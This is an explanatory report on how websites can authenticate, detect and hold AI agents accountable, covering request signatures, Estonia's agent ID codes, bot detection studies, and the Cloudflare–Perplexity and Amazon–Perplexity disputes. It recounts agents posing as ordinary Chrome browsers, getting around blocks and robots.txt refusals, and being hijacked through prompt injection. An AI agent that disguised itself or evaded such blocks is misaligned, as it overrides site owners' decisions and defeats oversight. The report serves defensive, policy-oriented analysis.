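The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a standard for signing web requests, *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421), in February 2024. It specifies how to sign chosen parts of a request, but not how to identify the signer or where to find the public key. Web Bot Auth, an IETF working group that started in 2025, has been filling those gaps for crawlers and agents.

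Before sending any orders, the travel company generates a secret key and a matching public key. It publishes the public key in a file called the key directory, at a standard location on its website. When the shop fetches that file, the site's ordinary web certificate shows that it came from the travel company's domain. The company also signs the directory with its secret key. Otherwise, a fraudster could copy the company's public key into his own directory and claim the company's requests as his.

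When the model outputs an order, the scaffolding turns it into a web request. It writes out the items to be signed in a fixed format, one per line, so that both sides will build exactly the same text. It then signs this text with the secret key and adds the signature to the request, along with a list of the signed items and the location of the key directory. The model never needs to see the key. For one cabin bag, a careful company might sign these items:

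| Signed item | Value in this order | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's domain name | The bag shop's | Someone passing the order to another shop |
| Type of request and page | Submission to the orders page | Someone redirecting it to another page |
| Hash of the order | Hash of "1 cabin bag, £60, Leeds" | A change to the quantity or address |
| Location of the key directory | The travel company's domain | Someone putting another company's name on it |
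| Creation and expiry times | 10:00:00 and 10:01:00 | Use of an old copy next week |
| Nonce, a random value used once | A long random string | A second use within the same minute |
| Key identifier | Hash of the public key | Confusion between several keys |
| Purpose tag | "web-bot-auth" | Use of a signature made for something else |

The shop's server finds the matching key in the directory. It rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature against that. If someone had changed the page, the rebuilt text would differ from the signed text and the check would fail. The signature covers only the hash of the order, so the shop must also hash the order it received and compare the result with the signed hash. A shop that skipped this could accept an order for 40 bags under a signature made for one.

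Nothing so far stops a replay, in which someone sends a copy of an earlier request. Suppose a dishonest employee at a company that handles the shop's web traffic copies the order at 10:00:05 and sends it again at 10:00:20. The signature is still correct and has not expired, but the shop has stored the nonce and refuses to accept it again. The shop can delete the nonce after 10:01, because the signature will have expired and the shop would reject the request anyway. At 50 orders a second, the shop needs to store at most 3,000 nonces, compared with 4.32 million if signatures lasted 24 hours. The nonce does not stop an agent from placing the same order twice, because the scaffolding would sign the second order with a new nonce.

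The early Web Bot Auth drafts required much less than the table contains. They recommended that signatures expire within 24 hours, and required neither a nonce nor a hash of the request's contents. That is reasonable for a website deciding whether to let a crawler read its pages. For a shop it is weak evidence, because such a signature shows that the travel company's software contacted the shop but does not commit the company to the bag, the price or the address. A shop that wants evidence for a later dispute must require a signature that covers the order.

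### From a valid signature to an accountable operator

When an agent cooperates, signing prevents an impostor from placing orders in the travel company's name just by copying its agent's name. The signature protects the ID against alteration and false authorship, but does not necessarily show which instance sent the order. If all the company's agents share one key, the company can write an instance number into the signed text. That number is self-attested, so the shop has only the company's word that it is right.

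A shop that takes a valid signature as proof that someone will answer for the agent is making several assumptions. One is that only the company controlled the signing key. If the company keeps the key in a file on its server, an intruder can copy it and sign orders from anywhere until the company removes the matching public key from its directory. Shops that saved an earlier copy of the directory may accept the forged orders for longer. A hardware security module, a device that signs on request but never releases the key, prevents copying, but an intruder who controls the server can still use it to sign orders.

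An attacker who hijacks an agent does not need access to its key. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) summarised developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025, which showed that attackers with ten attempts could make a prompt injection work about half the time. The scaffolding would then sign the attacker's order with the genuine key, as it would for a disobedient agent. In both cases the signature leads to an honest operator who wants to help, but by then the order has gone through.

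An operator can also deliberately let others use its key. A company might offer signing as a service and let 500 customers send requests under its name. The shop would see one signer with a mixed history. To find the customer behind a bad order, it would have to rely on the records of the signing company, which earns money from those customers.

A valid signature is also little evidence that anyone checked the operator. The key directory proves control of a domain name, which costs a few pounds a year, and there is often no public record of who bought it. An ordinary web certificate adds no evidence of the buyer's identity. A hostile operator can register a respectable-sounding domain and produce signatures that pass every step above. Checks against a company register or a bank account would make this harder, but they take time, which is why Warner's draft would let the FTC accept self-attestation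 at first.

Someone who can get one identifier this way can get a thousand and pose as a thousand agents, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. The threat model in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost, which seems right for any scheme that lets software create its own keys. Suppose the shop sells a limited-edition bag, one per agent, and a reseller can make £30 on each. If an identifier costs a penny, the reseller spends £10 on a thousand of them and makes £30,000 on the bags.

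The shop could charge a fee above £30, but the woman in Leeds would not pay that to buy one bag. A refundable deposit is fairer, because she gets it back and a cheat may not. If the shop catches a quarter of the reseller's identifiers and keeps their deposits, each deposit has to exceed £120 for the reseller to lose money on average. Without a cost like this, blocking an identifier after a fraud mostly punishes honest operators, who want to keep using the same name.

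Finally, the shop has to be able to collect money from the operator. A register could correctly name a company that has since dissolved, or a man with no assets in a country whose courts will not help. The shop would then know who is responsible but could not recover the price of the bags. A deposit, an insurance policy or a payment company's guarantee can cover the shop's loss, but each has to be arranged separately from the signature.

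### Central registers and decentralised identifiers

A central register could supply several of the missing checks. Its staff could check each applicant against official records, limit how many identifiers one person holds, and revoke identifiers centrally. However, the register would be an obvious target for attackers, and its owner could exclude competitors or critics. A national register would also have little power over foreign operators unless other countries recognised its decisions.

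Ramil and colleagues prefer decentralised identifiers, or DIDs, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. An agent's software generates a pair of keys, derives an identifier from the public key, and publishes a short document containing that key, often on a blockchain. Nobody has to approve this. A separate party, such as a regulator or an auditor, can sign a *verifiable credential* stating, for instance, that the identifier belongs to a certain company. The agent keeps the credential and shows it to a shop, which checks the issuer's signature.

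One argument against central registers is that they need a registrar everyone trusts and agents that stay in one place, whereas people can copy, alter and retire agents at machine speed on platforms that do not trust one another. This is convincing for single instances of an agent, because no government office could register the sub-agents that one company starts in an afternoon, most of which may be gone within minutes.

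For operators it is much weaker. The travel company lasts for years and is already in the official register of British companies. A DID is also unique only in that no two agents will end up with the same one by accident, so one person can still have thousands. To learn who is behind a DID, the shop needs a credential from an issuer it trusts, which means relying on a central authority again. Ramil and colleagues recognise that a key alone is not enough, because an operator could register a valid DID, build up a good reputation and then secretly swap in a malicious model. Their framework adds checks on the model, its behaviour and the human responsible.

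The two approaches can work together. A public register could list operators, and each operator could issue identifiers to its own instances, much as a company registers once with the state and then numbers its own invoices.

### Estonia's agent code

Estonia is trying to put AI agents into a state register. It is a natural place to try this because Estonians already identify themselves and sign documents online with a national ID card or the phone-based Mobile-ID and Smart-ID. On 17 June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed his AI advisory board's plan for "AI ID codes". According to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), AI could act for people, companies and organisations within clear limits, and others could verify and audit its actions. *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*, published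 by the public broadcaster's ERR News, quoted Michal as saying that it must be clear whom an agent acts for, what rights it has and who bears the final responsibility.

The announcement made headlines abroad, including one from Bloomberg that Estonia would grant bots legal rights. In August, Luukas Ilves (2026), a former chief information officer of the Estonian government writing in a personal capacity, replied in *Built for Delegation* that most of the coverage had missed the point. He described the plan as a modest extension of Estonia's existing identity and delegation systems to agents, with no new legal personhood. In September, Liina Vahtras (2026), the economy and industry minister, made the case for registration to an international audience in *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, which called for closing the "accountability gap" first.

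The economy ministry circulated a draft law on AI agents in October and allowed 12 days for comments. *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), from the Russian-language Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости, reported that practitioners, state bodies and lawyers criticised the draft, while the other ministries kept silent. By the deadline, the State Chancellery was the only government body that had approved it.

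The most detailed objections came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. It sent 11 pages of comments, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which draws on ERR's reporting. The company called the draft incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared, warned that adopting it in that form could be dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it. Arne Ansper, a development manager there, said registration alone would not make an agent secure; the agent would also have to prove who it is and sign documents about as reliably as people do with the ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. If the agent were less secure and people gave it broad authority, he said, overall security could fall.

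Vahtras replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, not give agents identities of their own. She justified state regulation with everyday examples, such as an agent that searches for a cheaper flight, picks a seat and pays with the user's credit card details. By then the government had narrowed the plan. The original version let both people and companies register agents, and each person could register several. The new version lets only individuals register, with one agent each, and the government will assess the results before going further.

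Her reply addresses the fear of robot citizens much better than it addresses Ansper's objection. A bank that receives a register code still has to find out whether the software it is dealing with is the agent that the code belongs to. If the only proof is the code itself, anyone who learns it can claim to be the woman's agent. If the proof is a weak password, attackers will target the agent instead of her well-protected ID card. Estonia could fix this by tying each code to its own cryptographic key, protected about as well as the keys on the card. That would take more work than adding a register entry, and probably more than 12 days of consultation.

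The narrower plan does make mass duplicates very hard to create, because every Estonian resident already has exactly one personal code and would be limited to one agent. But the code can't distinguish between instances. Someone who uses one agent for banking and another for shopping would have to either leave one unregistered or run both under the same code. If the user's bank account were then emptied, an investigator would have to work out which agent did it.

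The code also does not catch people who avoid using it. If a user gives an agent her own login and approves its requests on her phone, the bank sees only her. A fraudster has good reason to do the same. ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system* describes an Estonian working group's paper, which places an agent's limits in the systems that receive its actions. Under that approach, the bank would enforce a spending cap itself and use the code mainly to look up whose agent it was dealing with.

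The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November as an amendment to the Public Information Act (Teige, 2026, *Estonia’s Code for AI*). Its stated purpose was to make clear whether a person or an agent is acting, and to ensure that the agent's actions are safe, under control and linked to a specific person (Деловые ведомости, 2026, *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*). Supporters called the plan bold, while critics called it a publicity stunt. A register can help show whether a person or an agent is acting and link the agent's actions to a specific person, but safety and control depend on the keys and limits that Cybernetica wanted settled beforehand.

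### How many agents identify themselves

Some large companies adopted signed requests early. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's web requests in 2025. That August, Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, introduced a category of "signed agents". Its first members included ChatGPT agent and Goose, an agent from the payments company Block.

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents and found that most did not disclose by default that they were AI. At least six used browser labels and network addresses that made them look like human visitors. These counts of products don't show what share of agent traffic carries a signature. A single popular agent can send more requests than dozens of obscure ones, so that share could jump as soon as one big operator starts signing.

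Whether others follow depends on what they get for it. Chan and colleagues suggested that services could let agents with an ID skip the puzzles that keep out bots, or could limit how fast agents without one make financial transactions. They wanted services to keep admitting agents without an ID. They cited HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, as a precedent. It became normal without central enforcement because browser makers, search engines and others pushed for it.

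The comparison with HTTPS is only partly encouraging. Adopting HTTPS made a website look safer to visitors and had few drawbacks, whereas signing requests makes an agent easier to block. A shop that would rather sell through its own app may block it. Operators will sign if they expect websites to treat recognised agents better than unrecognised ones, so websites' policies matter at least as much as the standard.

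### The cost to privacy

If the woman's agent presents the same identifier everywhere, the airline, her pharmacy and a debt adviser can combine their records to track her. The risk is smaller when a signature identifies only the travel company, because she is one of its many customers. It is greatest for people who run an agent at home, because they are the operator the signature identifies.

Chan and colleagues thought that a user's identity might belong in an agent's ID only when the stakes are high, such as when the agent works with critical infrastructure, and that perhaps only government authorities should be able to read it. An agent's instructions may also contain private details about the user, but a counterparty would want to know if they include a "jailbreak", text meant to disable the model's safeguards. *Selective disclosure* would let the operator reveal whether the instructions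 contain a jailbreak and withhold the rest. The recipient can still pass that answer on, and a data breach can make it public.

Another remedy is to give each counterparty a different identifier for the same agent. This prevents the airline and the pharmacy from matching their records by identifier, but also from warning each other about a fraudulent agent. Somebody, such as the intermediary that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2025, has to keep the list that connects the identifiers. The arrangement protects people only if the intermediary resists both hackers and improper requests.

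*Blind signatures* avoid the list by letting a registrar confirm that a token belongs to some verified person without being able to recognise the token later. Suppose the registrar uses the toy keys from the flight booking, a secret key of 7 and a public key of 3 and 33. The woman's software makes a token whose hash is 4 and picks a random number, 2, to disguise it. It cubes the 2 to get 8, multiplies by 4 and sends the registrar the result, 32. The registrar checks who she is, raises 32 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, which happens to be 32 again. Her software divides that by 2 and gets 16. The registrar has seen neither the 4 nor the 16, but 16 is a valid signature on 4 because 16 cubed leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 33.

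The IETF standardised tokens of this kind in 2024 under the name Privacy Pass. A registrar could issue each verified person 20 a day, which would limit duplicates without tracking anyone. But if someone used a token for fraud, neither the shop nor the registrar could trace them. The tokens therefore suit browsing but not borrowing £10,000. Any rule that requires the same identifier for both will either reveal too much about people who are browsing or leave fraudulent borrowers untraceable.

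### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

All these schemes assume that nobody can forge a signature without the secret key. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

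The statement therefore does not show that anyone can forge an agent's signature today. Many signed web requests use Ed25519, a method based on elliptic curves, while others use RSA, which the toy example imitates. The statement does not establish whether either method is vulnerable. Bloomingbit (December 2026), in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, relayed a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA keys of the common 2,048-bit size.

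If a widely used signature method turned out to have a weakness, agents would be badly exposed, because key directories publish their public keys for anyone to download. An attacker who could compute the secret key from the public one could order bags in the travel company's name without breaking into its network. The company could also disown orders that its agent had placed, since nobody could tell genuine signatures from forged ones. A weakness in a hash function might instead let someone prepare two orders with the same hash, as with the fares of £180 and £191, and swap in the second after the first was signed.

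Operators can prepare by making their keys and signature methods easy to replace. RFC 9421 permits new signature methods, so a shop and a travel company could switch without redesigning the whole exchange. ML-DSA, one of the newer US standards, has signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, which is inconvenient for a busy website but manageable. Changing keys often would also help against a slow attack. If breaking a key took a month, a company that replaced its keys every week would be safe from forged orders.

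A signed order from 2026 may be evidence in a lawsuit in 2030, and by then someone may be able to forge a signature and date it 2026. An operator that wants its records to stay convincing should have an independent party timestamp them and sign them again with a newer method while the old signatures are still hard to forge.

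## Recognising agents that do not identify themselves

Signatures help a website recognise only the agents that sign. If the bag shop receives a valid signature, it knows that the order came from software with access to the travel company's key. If it receives none, the visitor could be a person, since people don't sign their requests, or an agent whose operator chose not to sign. A law that requires agents to identify themselves therefore can't be enforced in practice against an undeclared agent unless the shop can detect it some other way or every visitor, human or not, has to prove something on arrival.

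### Five kinds of signal

Websites were trying to recognise automated visitors long before AI agents existed. Their methods fall into five types, and each can mistake a person for a machine or miss an agent that looks like an ordinary visitor.

| Method | Signal it uses | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Network origin | Whether the visitor's address belongs to a data centre, an office or a home | Some people browse through a data centre, and many agents run at home |
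| Browser characteristics | Screen size, fonts, time zone, number of processor cores | Many agents use an ordinary browser on an ordinary computer |
| Timing and behaviour | How the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse | Keyboard and touchscreen users may not move a mouse at all |
| Challenge tests | The answer to a puzzle meant to be easy only for people | Agents can solve many puzzles, and some people can't |
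| Decoy content | A visit to a link or page that no person should find | Software that reads pages aloud to blind people may find it too |

Network origin and browser characteristics were more useful for recognising bots when most bots ran in data centres. An agent running in the user's own browser shares her home IP address, and its requests carry the same browser name as hers. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found that three agents had identical browser characteristics when they ran on the same Mac.

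Behaviour separates agents from people more clearly. According to *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), a person holds a mouse button down for about 100 to 120 milliseconds per click, while typical automation software releases it in under 10. In the *FP-Agent* study, the agents' pointers jumped straight to their targets, whereas people's pointers travelled across the page.

### What the tests found

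Wang and colleagues built a website that recorded visitors' behaviour and sent seven agents to it, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Each agent made 1,000 visits, in which it booked a flight, shopped or posted in a forum. The researchers also collected 546 sessions from 56 students at their university. They used 80 per cent of the data to train a program, also called FP-Agent, to tell the seven agents and the humans apart, and tested it on the rest.

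They measured the program's success by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the program misses visitors of one kind or mistakenly puts others in that group. The program scored 0.82 using browser characteristics alone and 0.999 using behaviour alone. It made no mistakes when it used both.

This result is weaker than it looks. A fifth of the 546 human sessions is about 109, and a detector that wrongly flags 2.7 per cent of human sessions would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of producing no false alarms in 109. The sessions also came from only 56 people, all undergraduates. They used their own computers, while the researchers ran several of the agents on a few test machines, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise those machines.

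In a harder test, the program was trained on two of the tasks and tested on the third. Its score using behaviour alone then fell to 0.63 for flight booking, but adding browser characteristics kept the score at 0.93 or above on every task. With behaviour alone, the program needed about three minutes of observation to reach its best accuracy, and most of the agents had finished by then. With browser characteristics added, it needed about one minute.

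The researchers also switched on the AI-blocking tools in Cloudflare's free service. Six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The tools stopped only Manus, which is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so they probably recognised it because it identified itself. Cloudflare's paid service might have done better, but the study did not test it.

Results like these can quickly become outdated. In August 2025, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, a guide for scientists who run studies online, described typing and mouse patterns as hard for agents to fake consistently. In November 2026, *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* reported that FP-Agent recognised every automated set-up that used default input, but mistook agents that imitate human input for people. A website can therefore expect behavioural detection to find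 agents whose operators aren't hiding them, such as most mass-market products, but to be much less reliable against hostile operators.

### False alarms in a million visits

A detector that performs well in tests can still flag more people than agents. Suppose the bag shop receives 1,000,000 visits, 1 per cent from undeclared agents and the rest from people. If its detector catches 95 per cent of the agent visits and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the human ones, it will flag 9,500 visits by agents and 9,900 by people.

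| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| People | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| All visits | 19,400 | 980,600 | 1,000,000 |

About half of the flagged visitors are human because people outnumber agents 99 to 1, which gives the detector many more chances to flag a person by mistake. If agents made 30 per cent of the visits, the same detector would flag 285,000 agents and 7,000 people, so only 2.4 per cent of the flagged visitors would be human. A ticket seller under attack from resellers could therefore reasonably use a detector that would be a nuisance on a library's website, where agents make a smaller share of the visits.

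To keep humans to one in every 20 flagged visitors, the shop would need a detector that wrongly flags no more than about 1 person in 2,000. Showing this accuracy would take about 6,000 human sessions without a false alarm, and the *FP-Agent* test had only about 109.

A second detector with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. It would confirm 9,025 of the flagged agents and only 99 of the flagged people. In practice the mistakes are often related. For example, a customer who can't use a mouse may look unusual to both detectors on every visit.

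How much false alarms matter depends on how the shop responds to them. Asking 9,900 people to confirm an order by email is annoying but tolerable, while refusing to serve them would be expensive and, for disabled customers, possibly unlawful. A regulator could hardly fine anyone based on an alarm that is wrong half the time, and would need further evidence, such as a decoy that only the suspected agent could have found.

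### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

Cloudflare used such a decoy in 2025 against Perplexity, whose AI service answers questions with information from the web. Some of Cloudflare's customers had excluded Perplexity in robots.txt, a website file that lists the pages automated visitors should not fetch but can't stop them from fetching those pages. The customers had also blocked Perplexity's two declared programs, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. They complained that Perplexity could still get their content.

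Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (4 August 2025) describes a test in which the company bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all automated visitors from them and asked Perplexity's service what they contained. The answers included detailed information from the pages. Cloudflare reported that when it blocked Perplexity's declared programs, further requests came from what looked like an ordinary Chrome browser, at network addresses outside Perplexity's published range. It counted 20 to 25 million declared requests a day across the web and 3 to 6 million undeclared ones. In the same test, ChatGPT's program stopped when told to. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic.

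In a post titled *Agents or Bots?* (2025), Perplexity replied mainly that a program fetching a page because a user has just asked about it is not a crawler, which collects pages in bulk. Perplexity also disputed the numbers, saying Cloudflare had mistaken unrelated traffic from BrowserBase for Perplexity's, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Perplexity stealth crawling cloudflare ai bots report*. BrowserBase is a cloud browser for AI agents that Perplexity said it used only "occasionally".

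Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* concluded that the reply reframed the core claim without disputing it. That seems right about the decoys but not about the volume. Almost nobody else knew the decoys' new addresses, so the detailed answers are strong evidence that some program had fetched the pages for Perplexity. The figure of 3 to 6 million depends on matching traffic at tens of thousands of other sites to the same program, and the decoys don't show how often that matching was wrong. Cloudflare also said that its paid detection system had scored all the undeclared activity it observed as automated. This is weaker evidence of the system's reliability than it seems, because the count excludes any activity that Cloudflare failed to notice.

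Perplexity's distinction between fetching and crawling has some merit. A person who asks for one page could have opened it in a browser, and robots.txt was not written for browsers. But Perplexity had given its user-driven program a separate name, and the complaining customers had blocked that name too, so the undeclared requests overrode their decision to refuse users' agents. Cloudflare had a commercial interest, since it sells bot detection and had just begun to let websites charge AI companies for access.

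### Amazon's lawsuit over the Comet browser

Perplexity's dispute with Amazon raised the same issue in court. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in agent, the Assistant, that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to add a "user-agent string" (a line of text sent with each request) that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

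Amazon's lawyer gave the company's version of events in a letter of 31 October 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025). Perplexity had placed orders through its own Amazon accounts in 2024 and agreed to stop. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Perplexity's Comet agent in the store, presenting itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked it. Amazon alleges that a new version of Comet got around the block within 24 hours.

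Kaba argued that a store has to know when an agent is shopping so that it can monitor the agent and protect customers' data. He cited reports that outsiders could hijack Comet with prompt injections. He also complained that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery option and that it made Amazon's shopping experience worse.

According to Search Engine Journal's summary, Perplexity answered that Comet acts for users who have given it access to their own accounts, and that a user's agent has the same permissions as the user. In a post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), the company accused Amazon of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying". On this view, a customer who may buy something herself may also choose software to buy it for her, and the shop has no more right to know about that software than about her choice of browser.

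Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The courts have gone back and forth since:

- On 9 March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon", as Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her.
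- About a week later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put that order on hold (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).
- On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. It held that the user, and not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the Assistant is "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).
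- Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case on 18 August, according to FindLaw (2026). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).
- On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, which relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

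None of these rulings settles whether a user's agent must identify itself. The appeals court limited its decision to the word "access" in the hacking laws and the facts before it. It added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon can therefore argue that customers who send an undeclared agent break their contract. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, pointed out in comments on McCarthy's article that this could leave users legally exposed. The judges had partly avoided that outcome because they worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could make using an agent a crime.

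Amazon's security argument is serious, because a store that recognises an agent can set a lower spending limit or ask the customer to confirm an order. But Amazon wanted to be able to exclude the agent altogether, and an operator that expects exclusion has little reason to identify itself. Warner's draft law would reduce that conflict by giving registered agents a right to enter large platforms. A narrower rule could let a store require disclosure but forbid it to refuse an agent solely because the agent competes with the store's own recommendations. Enforcing that rule would mean judging the store's motives, which is much harder than checking for a signature.

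The day before it filed the amended complaint, Amazon also began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details, Constantin reported. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could not see passwords. Amazon noticed both Comet and Muse although neither company had declared its agent, which shows that a large store can sometimes recognise a popular product. The store could install such a product and study it. Amazon would have no copy to study if a customer built an agent at home, and no well-known company to sue.

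### Proving that a person is present

A website can let people prove that they are human instead of trying to recognise every agent. *Personhood credentials* (2024) defines a *personhood credential* as an issuer's digital statement that it believes the holder is a real person and has not given her a credential before. The holder enrols once, and websites can later ask for evidence that she has the credential without learning who she is. A forum might, for example, allow three accounts per credential.

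Issuers can check applicants in several ways. *Linking Souls to Humans* (2023) describes scans of palms, irises or fingerprints, and a "web of trust", which analyses social connections to tell people from machines and find repeat applicants. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) mentions Idena, a blockchain that uses a Turing test, which requires applicants to respond as a human would. Each new generation of models weakens this kind of test but not an iris scan done in person.

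All of this certifies only what was true on the day of enrolment. To conclude that a person is present now, the website must also make the weak assumption that she has not handed the credential to an agent. Comet's users already let an agent into their Amazon accounts because it saved them time. If the woman in Leeds keeps her credential on a computer that her agent controls, the agent, hijacked or not, may be able to present it as easily as it enters her password.

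An issuer can make this harder by locking the credential in the phone's hardware and requiring a fingerprint for each use. The fingerprint shows that the holder approved a request at that moment, but not that she typed what came next. Requiring a fingerprint at every step would make both cheating and ordinary browsing tedious.

People can also rent their credentials out. Suppose a website allows one account per credential and a fraudster wants 10,000 accounts. If people will rent theirs out for £5 each, the accounts cost £50,000, whereas creating them with software might cost almost nothing. That expense would end many kinds of spam, but it would not stop a fraud that earns £20 an account, or an honest user whose agent needs only one account. The credential is therefore much better for enforcing a limit on the number of accounts than for enforcing a ban on agents.

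*Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes instead that a person vouch for every client, meaning every program that connects to a website. The proposal does not try to keep agents out. But vouching means little if the person risks nothing by it, and a credential that hides her name also protects her from lawsuits. A website could give each credential a pseudonym that works only there and ban the pseudonym after a fraud, which would keep her off that website but would not get the victim's money back.

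Such credentials would also exclude some people. Iris and fingerprint scans fail for some, others lack a suitable phone or identity documents, and a web of trust favours people with many online connections. If 2 per cent of a country's 50 million adults could not enrol, a million people would lose access to any website that required a credential. Accepting more issuers would help them, but it would weaken the limit on how many credentials each person can use, because each issuer checks only whether it has enrolled the applicant before. One person might be able to use 12 credentials on a website that accepted 12 issuers.

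Proof of personhood also creates a risk of surveillance. Blind signatures can keep an issuer from learning which websites a holder visits, but they don't protect the enrolment records, and someone whose iris scan leaks can't replace her iris. If proof of personhood were easy to provide, websites would also be tempted to demand it for things that now require no proof, such as reading the news. If a government issued the only credential that websites accepted, it could punish a critic by refusing to renew hers, even without tracking her browsing.

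## Proving which model and software are running

The travel company can change its agent's software and keep signing orders with the same key. Suppose a certifier has tested release 5.2 of the agent, including the model and a filter that blocks suspicious payments. Before relying on that test, the bag shop would need evidence that the order it received came from the certified model with its safeguards in place. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), identity systems based on software alone cannot provide this evidence.

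### How a chip reports what it has loaded

*Remote attestation* provides some of that evidence through a signed report from a chip stating which software it is running. It relies on a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. For the travel assistant, it could work like this:

1. The certifier publishes a hash of the release it tested, which becomes the approved value.
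2. The travel company loads the release into a TEE. The chip hashes the software as it loads, and this hash is the *measurement*.
3. The shop sends a random number. The chip puts it in a report with the measurement, the version of the chip's own internal software (its firmware) and a hash of the order.
4. The chip signs the report with a secret key that its maker has certified.
5. The shop, or a verifier it trusts, checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, then compares the measurement with the approved value.

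The random number, called a nonce, prevents the company from reusing an old report. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for the open-source agent OpenClaw on Amazon's cloud. In tests, the check caught all 10 attempts to alter the safety filter's code, all 100 to alter the report and all 100 to alter the agent's answer.

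However, a measurement covers only what the system's designers include in it. Jin and colleagues measured the filter program but left out the developer's own agent to keep its design secret. Their program also called outside services for both the agent's model, GPT-5.1, and the content filter's model, Llama Guard 3, so the report could show which services the program was written to contact, but not which models answered. To prove that, the operator would have to run the models inside the TEE, and the measured software would have to check each model's file before using it.

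The standards for attestation are partly finished. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) cites the IETF's general architecture from 2023 and a standard report format from 2025. Common formats for a verifier's conclusions were still drafts in May 2026.

### Current chips and the cost in speed

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can protect a whole virtual machine, the software-defined computer that a cloud customer typically rents. Nvidia's recent AI accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, extend this protection to the running model. They encrypt the model's data as it moves between chips and produce their own attestation reports.

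In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads with and without confidential computing protection on a server with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. The protection reduced a model's output by about 1 to 3 per cent when they configured the software well, and by 30 to 40 per cent when they didn't. It made training a model 10 to 13 per cent slower. They did not measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection is secure.

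Jin and colleagues' smaller system ran 25 to 38 per cent slower inside the TEE, and each attestation report added a tenth of a second. The system also needed a bigger computer, which cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent. For a company that serves thousands of customers, speed is no longer a strong argument against attestation.

### How an attested agent can still do harm

Even a genuine report about approved software doesn't show that the software is safe. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the safety filter Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content. Users can verify a filter only if its code is public, but public code also lets a malicious developer practise getting past it. The researchers therefore warn against advertising proof that a filter ran as proof of safety.

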